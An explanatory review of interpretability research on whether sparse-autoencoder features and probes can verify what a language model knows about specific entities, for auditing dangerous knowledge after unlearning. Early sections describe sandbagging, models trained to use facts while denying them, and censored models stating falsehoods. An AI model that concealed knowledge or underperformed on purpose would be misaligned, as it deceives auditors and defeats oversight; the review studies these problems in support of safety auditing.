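# Can feature activations verify what a language model knows about specific dangerous entities?

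## What would count as verifying a model's knowledge of an entity?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Training on very large collections of text adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, which come to store much of what the texts contain, including facts about particular people, places, organisms, chemicals and computer programs. Most of these facts are harmless, but some would help a person build a weapon or break into a computer system. AI companies and government bodies therefore test models for hazardous knowledge, usually with a set of questions. A growing body of research instead examines the numbers a model computes while it reads a question, to look for knowledge that its replies do not show.

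That hope arises because questioning a model may not reveal what it knows. Suppose an auditor asks a model about a particular toxin and gets a wrong answer or a refusal. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may be withholding it, either because its developer trained it to refuse or because it is deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) points out that outputs alone cannot distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that withholds it, since both can give the same wrong answer. The paper defines a model as knowing an answer if it gives that answer when under no pressure to conceal it, and as concealing the answer if it knows it but outputs a different one.

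Withholding also happens outside the laboratory. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and Tran, 2026) examines the Chinese Qwen3 models, which frequently produce falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. The correct answers indicate that the models have the knowledge.

A model can also fail to produce a fact it has learned even when it isn't withholding anything. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the text that originally surrounded them, but they could not recall 25–33% of the facts when asked ordinary questions unless they first reasoned at length. So a wrong answer is fairly weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, even when the model is answering as well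 as it can.

### Recognising, recalling and using

An entity is a specific named thing, and "knowing about" one can mean at least three things. The band Oasis, an example from Calderon and colleagues, illustrates them. A model may recognise the name, meaning that its internal activity differs from what an invented band's name would produce. It may recall particular facts, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. It may also use such facts in a task, such as planning a tour of places from the band's early career.

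In practice, a model can reach one of these levels without reaching another. Models that can say where a band first played often fail the reverse question of which band first played there, although Calderon and colleagues found them no worse at picking the right answer to reverse questions from a list. Models can even use a fact without stating it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to apply a fact in their replies while denying that they knew it.

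Knowledge of an entity is also different from ability in its domain. A model might do well on a general test of British pop music without knowing about Oasis, or recall a dozen facts about Oasis and be poor at music history. Similarly, an auditor can learn little from a virology exam about what a model knows of one particular virus, and a model that recalls which family a virus belongs to does not necessarily know anything useful to an attacker.

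Even recall of a single fact needs a definition before anyone can verify it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Empire State Building, its location, and New York City. One generated answer is a poor test, because answers vary with the wording of the question and the way the model samples its words. So they take a range of plausible answers, pair every correct one with every incorrect one, and compute, for each question $q$,

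$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Averaging over different wordings gives the model's degree of knowledge of that fact, where 1 is perfect knowledge. The scores may come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal activity. On about 1,700 questions and three openly available models, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, with internal scores than with output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

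Calderon and colleagues instead distinguish between encoding a fact and knowing it. By their definitions, a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context resembling the training text, and *knows* it only if it answers each of four differently framed questions correctly more often than not. Encoding, the looser standard, seems the right one for an audit of dangerous knowledge, since someone trying to extract a fact needs only one approach that works.

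Research on recognition uses a coarser label. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The paper acknowledges that some entities will be in the wrong group because the model guessed correctly or knew facts it was not asked about. An auditor cannot learn from this label which facts the model knows.

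### What there is to read inside a model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. The vector at one layer and one position in the text is called a hidden state, and the numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. To study an entity, researchers often read the hidden state at the last token of its name, because by then the model has processed the whole name.

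A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected a random sample of neurons from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts, which makes them poor candidates for "the Oasis unit". Such results led many researchers to work with features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a unit that detects that direction, and it tends to respond to one concept. It usually draws on many neurons.

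The common tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i).$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $\mathbf{b}$ a constant vector, $F$ the number of features, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ how strongly that feature fires. The SAE computes $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ by measuring how far the hidden state points along a learned vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, adding an offset $c_i$, and replacing any negative result with zero. Training minimises the difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the total firing, so most features stay at zero for any given token.

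Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An audit that looks only at features would miss whatever is in the remainder. Features also have no built-in names, so people or other models label them by reading the texts on which they fire. One feature fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and also responded to pictures of the bridge.

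A researcher using a probe chooses the question in advance. A probe is a small model trained on hidden states with known labels, such as whether a statement is true or false, and then tested on examples it has not seen. The simplest kind learns a single direction. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used a more powerful one, which generates a free-text answer from the hidden states of a chosen layer. A successful probe puts a lower bound on the information in the hidden state, as *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) explains, but only if the researcher compares its accuracy with a null, which is the accuracy expected without that information. A failed probe sets no upper bound, because another probe might have succeeded.

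Features and probes only read. To find out whether the model makes use of a direction, researchers intervene on it. They can switch a feature off, by setting $f_i$ to zero and letting the computation continue, or they can steer with it, by adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

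The two interventions can give different results. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) examines a feature in a small Google model that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer to a related biology question with a probability above 0.99. Forcing the feature to about −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with the same confidence. Neither intervention changed the model's weights. So the model did not need the feature to be on to answer correctly, and the wrong answer at −20 does not show that the fact was stored there.

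### Removing knowledge and hiding it

Verification matters most after someone has tried to remove chosen knowledge from a model. Unlearning attempts this through further training, and the forget set is the material whose content it should remove. Model editing changes the weights to alter or delete one fact. Either can result in suppression, where the model still holds the knowledge but stops outputting it, or in erasure, where the model no longer holds it. Which one results partly reflects what the method targets. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes methods that target training data's influence on a model's weights from methods that target the model's outputs.

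Reisizadeh and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a model's failure to output information is weak evidence that it lacks that information. A model's last step converts a hidden state into next-token probabilities, and that step can be insensitive to a direction along which the hidden state still encodes the information. Their experiments and those of others suggest that current unlearning methods often leave information in the hidden state that the outputs don't reveal.

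Erasure has no settled test. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", reserves the term for methods that aim to match a model trained from scratch without the forget set. That standard suits a hazard auditor less well than a person who wants their data withdrawn, because the retrained model may still have the fact from other documents. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, and accepts that a little further training may restore some of it. If anyone can download and retrain the model's weights, an auditor would want more than that. It is unclear how much more is achievable, and the survey *SoK* (2025) considers full and irreversible erasure hard to guarantee.

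### What the standard benchmarks measure

Three public benchmarks supply much of the evidence on removal, and only one of them is built around entities.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) lists 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) lists fewer, with 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, which Amazon uses to measure recall of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest score. The result is the percentage of correct answers, and guessing yields 25%.

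Li and colleagues deliberately left the most sensitive material out of WMDP and wrote questions about closely related material instead. They also kept 122 sensitive biology questions private, and two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a proxy for knowledge of a domain. They interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows.

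Neither reading is specific to one entity. The benchmark's categories are topics, such as viral vector research, and the score is an average over all of them. If five of the 1,273 questions concerned one organism, getting all five wrong instead of right would lower a model's score by only 0.4 percentage points. Lucky guesses also raise the score. Farrell and colleagues found that a small model scored 44% on the biology questions but answered only 172 of the 1,273 (13.5%) correctly under all 24 orderings of the options.

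*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is much closer to the auditor's question. It used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. Because the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned the facts from this training. The task is then to make the model forget everything about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The main measure is a truth ratio, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right one, adjusted for length. A statistical test compares these ratios with those of a model that was never trained on those authors, and forgetting counts as good when the test finds no significant difference. Further questions check that the model still works on other invented authors, real authors and general facts. With this design, researchers can be certain what the model once knew, which nobody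 can be for a real pathogen that appears in many documents.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses six criteria to evaluate the unlearning of whole bodies of text, in this case BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. To test verbatim memory, it gives the model the opening of a passage and measures how much the continuation overlaps with the original. To test knowledge, it measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. A privacy score measures whether an outsider could detect that the model had trained on the texts, relative to a retrained model, and should be near zero. The other three criteria cover general usefulness, large removals and repeated requests. As with WMDP, the scores are averages, here over a corpus, so they don't show what the model retains about any one character.

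### When a signal and the facts disagree

Any signal an auditor reads, such as a feature or a probe, either fires or doesn't, and the model either stores the fact or doesn't.

| | The model holds the fact | The model does not hold the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The signal fires** | Knowledge correctly confirmed | False positive: the auditor reports knowledge that is not there |
| **The signal is silent** | False negative: the auditor misses knowledge that is there | Absence correctly indicated |

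A signal that tracks something related to a fact can easily produce false positives. A feature may fire because the text mentions an entity, or because the name is familiar, even if the model hasn't learned the fact being tested. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

Searching for features can produce false negatives. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They also found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present than to measure whether the concept is present when the feature fires. The published checks on features are therefore better at catching false positives than false negatives, and even those checks test whether a feature matches a text's topic, not whether the model knows a fact about that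 topic.

Confirming that a model holds a fact therefore takes different evidence from ruling it out. One signal is enough to confirm it, provided that signal rarely fires on facts the model lacks. To rule it out, the auditor has to rely on the signal's absence, and so needs to know how often the signal fails to fire on facts the model does hold. Measuring that rate requires a set of comparable facts that the model demonstrably holds. Even if one layer, wording or probe shows no signal, another might.

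A signal that fires can be good evidence that a model holds a fact, while one that doesn't fire may leave it likely that the model holds the fact anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a signal fires on 80% of the facts a model holds and on 10% of those it lacks. An auditor who starts at even odds should become 89% confident that the model holds the fact if the signal fires, and drop to 18% if it doesn't. But if the auditor starts at 95%, the low end of what Calderon and colleagues found for the strongest models on Wikipedia facts, there is still an 81% chance that the model holds the fact when the signal doesn't fire.

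Nobody has published the error rates that such a calculation would need for dangerous entities. Little public work tests models on named dangerous entities. Ferrando and colleagues used basketball players, films, cities and songs, and Gekhman and colleagues asked about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Public work on hazards mostly relies on WMDP and its topics, partly because publishing a set of sensitive questions would help attackers. Many of the more specific tests that developers run are private. Templeton and colleagues found features for dangerous content, including bioweapons, but warned against inferring much from the existence of these features.

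The basic tools should also apply to dangerous entities, since a model computes hidden states for a toxin's name in the same way as for a footballer's, but the error rates may well differ. A dangerous entity can be rarer in the training text, the model's developer may have filtered out documents about it, and the model has often been trained to refuse questions on the subject. Any of these could change when a signal fires.

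## What does a feature that recognises an entity detect?

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that respond to whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B (2 billion and 9 billion weights), for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They used the answers to classify entities as known or unknown.

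Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, covers every layer of these models. The researchers checked which of its features fired on the last token of each name, and gave each feature $j$ a separation score:

$$s_j = \frac{\text{known entities on which } j \text{ fires}}{\text{all known entities}} - \frac{\text{unknown entities on which } j \text{ fires}}{\text{all unknown entities}}$$

A feature that fired on every known entity and no unknown one would score 1. Swapping the two terms gives the score for features that detect unknown entities. Since a feature might work for basketball players but fail for songs, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. They excluded any feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. This left one "known entity" feature and one "unknown entity" feature per model.

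The best features sat in the middle layers and fired almost exclusively on either known or unknown entities. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature fires on "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature fires on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". A search of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B found similar features at similar depths.

A test on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended gave less clear results. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown feature fired on 53% of the titles and the known feature on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13.4% in Llama. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data, so some firings of the known feature may be correct. But in Gemma 2 2B at least 41% of the titles activated neither feature, so an auditor can't assume that one feature fired because the other didn't.

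Predictability alone doesn't explain the features, even though familiar names are also easier to predict. Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activations on ordinary web text with the probability the model had given each token, and found correlations between 0 and 0.07.

### What happens when researchers force the features on

The next experiments used the chat versions of the models, which sometimes decline to answer because they lack information. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown feature's direction to the hidden state raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate to nearly 100% for all four entity types. Adding the known feature's direction reduced refusals only slightly, while removing the unknown feature's direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state reduced them much more.

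Steering could also make a model fabricate answers. Gemma 2 2B normally refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but turning up the known feature made it invent an answer. The effects were weaker in the other two models, and in Llama the known feature did not reduce refusals. The vectors added to steer the models were large, at around twice the length of the hidden state in the Gemma models.

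The SAEs were trained on the base models, yet their features changed how the chat models behaved. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that chat training reuses a signal the base model already had.

Steering changed whether the model attempted an answer about Wilson Brown, not what it knew about him. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the same in Qwen3-1.7B. Pushing the model's hidden state along a direction away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, while answers that were already correct stayed correct. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens and not the knowledge behind it.

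### The attention heads that carry attributes

Recognition features may also affect recall. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching to find the heads that matter for recall. They copied activations from a run with a known entity into a run with an unknown one and measured how much this restored the known entity's answer. Early heads gather the parts of a name into its last token. Later heads move attributes from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

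Two of these later heads in Gemma 2 2B mattered across entity types. They promoted words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Jamaican" and "reggae" for the song "Boombastic".

Both heads pay more attention to a name when the entity is known. Steering with the unknown feature lowered that attention even for known entities, and steering with the known feature raised it for unknown ones. The researchers compared these effects with those of ten random features. The known feature raised average attention significantly more than any of the ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven of them in Llama. The unknown feature lowered it significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B it beat only one, though the second-ranked unknown feature did much better.

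So a recognition feature helps control whether the model recalls an entity's attributes. The attributes are elsewhere in the hidden state, where later heads read them. This matters for an audit because a model might fail to retrieve a fact it does hold if the unknown-entity feature fired by mistake.

### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, mapped how those features strengthened or weakened one another on a given prompt, and tested the map by intervening on the real model.

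When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. The map shows that a group of "can't answer" features produces this reply. Features that fire on any conversation between a user and the assistant drive this group, so the model declines by default. A group of "unfamiliar name" features also promotes declining, and these features too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

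Features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the default "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Turning up the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Turning them down for Jordan sometimes made it give words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The researchers then asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy and one by Josh Batson, both real AI researchers. Batson is one of the study's authors.

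| Name | Who it is | Default "can't answer" response | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Famous basketball player | Switched off | Correct sport |
| Michael Batkin | No known sports figure | Stays on | Declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | Well-known AI researcher | Suppressed | Names a paper he didn't write |
| Josh Batson | Less well-known AI researcher | Stays on | Declines |

For Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not co-author. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. They still inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model output a plausible guess from Karpathy's field. When the researchers substantially suppressed the known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually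 declined to answer.

This seems to be a fairly clear example of a familiar name prompting an answer that the model couldn't support. It shows that the known-answer features can fire when the model isn't about to retrieve the right fact, though it doesn't prove that the model held no facts about Karpathy's papers. The model also treated Batson, a real researcher with real papers, much as it treated Batkin.

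The circuit only partly explains the model's behaviour. Turning on the "unfamiliar name" features alone did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked were strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their maps gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

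### Recognition and recall come apart

The same known-entity feature activates for a film, a city and a basketball player. Its output is a single number, so we can't tell from it whether the model knows the film's director, its release date, both or neither.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured recognition and accuracy on the same names. The subjects were four Polish-language models, Bielik, with between 1.5 and 11 billion weights. The test set had 42 famous, 42 obscure but real, and 42 invented entities in each of four groups: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. One measure needed no training at all. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in a layer, then

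$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2,$$

and a high value of IPR, the inverse participation ratio, means that a few neurons carry most of the activity. This ratio and a related entropy measure separated famous from invented names well, and a trained probe did so almost perfectly. The probe's score below is the chance that it correctly ranks a random famous athlete against a random invented one, where 0.5 is guessing. The other columns count the famous athletes for whom all five sampled one-sentence descriptions were correct.

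| Model | Probe, famous vs invented | Fully correct, strict judge | Fully correct, key facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's activations distinguished the famous names, but the model could not describe any of those athletes without an error that the strict judge caught. A typical mistake was crediting the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world title he never won. The strict judge also failed some answers only because they were cut off, so the key-facts column is probably fairer, but both columns show a large gap between recognising the names and describing the athletes correctly.

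Brzezinka then tried to predict which of the famous athletes the model would describe correctly. The results were inconsistent across models and thresholds. Among the adequately sized cases, a probe on the 11B model did best, scoring 0.93, which Brzezinka treats as suggestive. Ferrando and colleagues found something similar with Gemma. A different feature, which fires on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, was the best they found for telling right answers from wrong ones, and it scored only 0.73.

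A likely reason is that names are much more common in training text than any particular fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of a famous bridge whose name appears thousands of times but whose opening year appears in only a small fraction of those mentions. The paper finds that the gap between knowing names and knowing dates widens as entities become more prominent. If dangerous entities follow the same pattern, a model's familiarity with a notorious toxin would be poor evidence that it knows any one technical detail.

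Some neurons are much more specific than the shared feature. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for single neurons that respond consistently to one entity, using 200 popular people and places. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the Obama neuron's activity cut the model's recall about Obama to 12% of normal and left recall about Trump almost unchanged. For 131 of the 200 entities, the chosen neuron passed this kind of test. The evidence was weaker in the six other models.

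Even a neuron like this doesn't show which facts the model holds. The right answer was among Qwen's five most likely next tokens for only 109 of 262 questions about the entities that passed. An auditor who wants to check for particular facts has to train a probe for them.

### Is familiarity still good enough for screening?

An auditor with a list of several thousand names might argue that familiarity is enough for a first pass. Measuring it requires running the model once per name, without generating an answer. The model probably has little information about an entity whose name never appeared in its training data, so the auditor could reserve more intensive tests for the names that look familiar.

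Asking the model directly doesn't work as well. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of invented names. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, and found two refusals and one hedge. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), ten models leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions on average, although their internal scores carried information about which questions were unanswerable. Most of those questions lacked a definite answer or a needed document, so they only partly resemble questions about unfamiliar names.

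*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses a stricter behavioural test. It asks 36 models an open question about each entity and counts the entity as recognised only if the answer contains a specific correct fact that the question didn't give away. Such an answer is better evidence of knowledge than a familiarity signal, but the test misses any knowledge a model withholds.

Screening by activations has its own problems. Wording affects the results. Brzezinka's probes usually transferred well between kinds of entity, but one trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes in the 7B model, where the two sets used different question stems. When cities and writers shared a stem, a probe trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities, although transfer in the other direction was still weaker. The form of the name can also matter. In Gemma, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates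 the unknown feature, whereas Yona and colleagues found the same neuron in Qwen with most variants of "Barack Obama". A chemical or a piece of malware may have several names, and an auditor who tried only one could wrongly drop it from the list. The dictionary may also lack a suitable feature.

An auditor would learn very little from screening for notorious entities, however, because any model trained on news reports will probably recognise their names.

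A more ambitious idea is to extract the list from the model itself. The blog post *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features* tries this on GPT-2 Small, an old and very small OpenAI model. The author noticed that a neuron in the first layer tends to fire on familiar two-token names, and that one attention head attends strongly to the first token when the pair is familiar. The author then used the weights to compute how strongly that head would respond to each of about 2.5 billion possible pairs. Filtering by this response left roughly 1 million pairs, and a threshold on the neuron's activity cut the list further.

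The resulting list includes "Hong Kong", "Tampa Bay" and "Elizabeth Warren", but also "Marshall Kong" and "Capitol dioxide". The author thinks at least half the pairs are real. Many of the false ones attach the wrong first name to a famous surname, and the neuron misses some names that the model knows. The list also contains "ice cream" and "real estate", so the method seems to detect familiar word pairs in general.

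A commenter asked whether a simpler method would work as well, such as sampling a first token and letting the model predict the second. The author accepted that a probe could also produce such a list, though more slowly, if someone ran the model on every pair. Longer names would make that exhaustive search much harder. Three tokens allow about 127 trillion combinations, and many scientific names are at least that long.

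### Rare and technical entities

None of these studies measures recognition of rare pathogens, toxins or malware, or of harmless technical entities that are equally rare. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate their features with a few sentences about an invented alloy, plant and device, but give no error rates for these examples. Brzezinka's obscure entities are all real people or places. The models' activations separated obscure athletes from famous ones with scores of 0.97 or better. Scores for separating obscure athletes from invented ones were lower, at 0.70–0.82, and Brzezinka warns against using the signal to tell obscure entities from invented ones.

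Kazei comes a little closer, since the obscure questions cover science as well as history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. Kazei therefore compared each probe with simple predictors that used only the question. The hidden state added 7.4 percentage points of accuracy in telling refusals from wrong answers in Qwen, and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. Without such a comparison, a probe might appear to detect unfamiliar toxins when it was responding to how the questions were written.

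*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the Gemma study, covers the most technical material. The researchers trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. Their prompts included topics such as how viral DNA replicates, and they also tested the probes on medical questions. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe scored 0.87, against 0.71 for a method based on the model's uncertainty over meanings. The labels came from web searches that checked whether each item in an answer was real. The probes therefore judge what the model has just written, and an auditor couldn't use them to learn what it knows about an entity it hasn't mentioned. The probes also worked on text from other models, which suggests that they partly detect what invented text looks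 like in general.

Technical names could cause errors that athletes' names don't. Many chemical and biological names combine common parts, so a feature might fire on the name of a compound absent from the model's training data because each part is familiar, much as GPT-2's neuron fired on "Marshall Kong". It is unclear whether the middle-layer features in larger models would respond to unfamiliar names in this way.

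## Can a probe show which facts a model holds about an entity?

A recognition feature indicates at most that a name is familiar. To look for a particular fact, such as which company makes a certain bus, researchers usually train a probe on hidden states with known labels. A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are a direction and an offset that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for one label and low for the other.

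The label a probe is trained to predict limits what the probe can reveal. Some probes predict the fact itself, such as a person's home country. Others take a question with a proposed answer and predict whether the answer is correct. A third kind predicts what share of questions about an entity the model would get right, which indicates how much the model knows but not which facts.

### Why a probe might succeed

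A probe that gives the right answer about an entity may have read it from the model, learned it from the probe's own training examples, or been given a prompt that revealed the answer. For example, Gekhman and colleagues asked models which company produces the Volvo B58, and the name strongly hints at the answer.

Researchers keep the facts they test out of a probe's training data to stop the probe from learning the answers itself. Removing duplicate questions isn't enough, because a probe trained on the fact that Ann is married to Bob might later get Bob's spouse right without any information from the model. So for questions about marriage, Gekhman and colleagues made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was an answer in the test, or vice versa. They also chose facts that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse, which has billions of possible answers compared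 with only about 200 for a country's capital.

Random labels offer another check. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task, which gives each word a fixed but random label. These labels have no connection to what the model has learned, so a probe that predicts them well has presumably memorised them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe found the information they were looking for or exploited something else, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tests, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

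Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends partly on the model's hidden states, so it doesn't isolate what the probe can do alone.

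A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would let the model solve a task. Some positions in the reasoning succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With facts about entities, the shortcut might be the type of entity or the wording of the question.

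Researchers can test whether the prompt gives an answer away by checking how well a probe does on a different model that reads the same text. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on the hidden states of other models that read the same questions. If both do equally well, the signal is probably not specific to the examined model. A cleaner comparison uses a copy of the model that never saw the fact, which researchers can easily arrange with invented entities. If a probe on that copy still gives the right answer, the answer can't have come from the model's knowledge of the fact.

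### Estimating how much a model knows

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested whether a model's hidden state for a name predicts how many questions about that entity the model can answer. They took 3,472 entities, wrote roughly five questions for each, and measured the share the model answered correctly. They then gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name. They trained a probe called KEEN to predict the share from the hidden state at the name's last token, averaged over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. No entity appeared in both the training and test sets.

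Across six models, KEEN's predictions had a correlation of 0.58–0.68 with the models' actual accuracy. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of only 0.25–0.32, so KEEN measures more than an entity's fame. Still, correlations of 0.58–0.68 account for only 34–46% of the variation in accuracy between entities. KEEN also tended to overestimate accuracy for entities the model knew little about, which would produce false positives in an audit.

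The score may partly reflect what kind of thing an entity is. Gottesman and Geva trained another version of KEEN on how strongly each hidden state promotes each word in the model's vocabulary. Words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted score, and the models knew more than average about a sample of politicians, sports clubs and films. If the same applies to hazards, a toxin from a well-documented family might score highly even if the model knew little about that particular toxin.

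Better evidence comes from changing what a model knows. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity, and did this separately for 20 entities. Accuracy on questions about the chosen entity rose by 0.16 on average, and its KEEN score rose by 0.18, although they had trained the probe beforehand. Greater familiarity with the name could explain some of the increase in the score.

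Accuracy on other entities fell, while their KEEN scores hardly moved. For 85 entities on which average accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, the researchers took the hidden states for each name from an intermediate layer and inserted them just before the model's last layer, bypassing most of the later layers. Average accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level. The information was still in the hidden states, as the KEEN scores had suggested, but the later layers kept the model from using it.

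An auditor can't use KEEN to find out which facts a model has. In Gottesman and Geva's example, a score of 55% for Napoleon doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

### Facts that models hold but don't state

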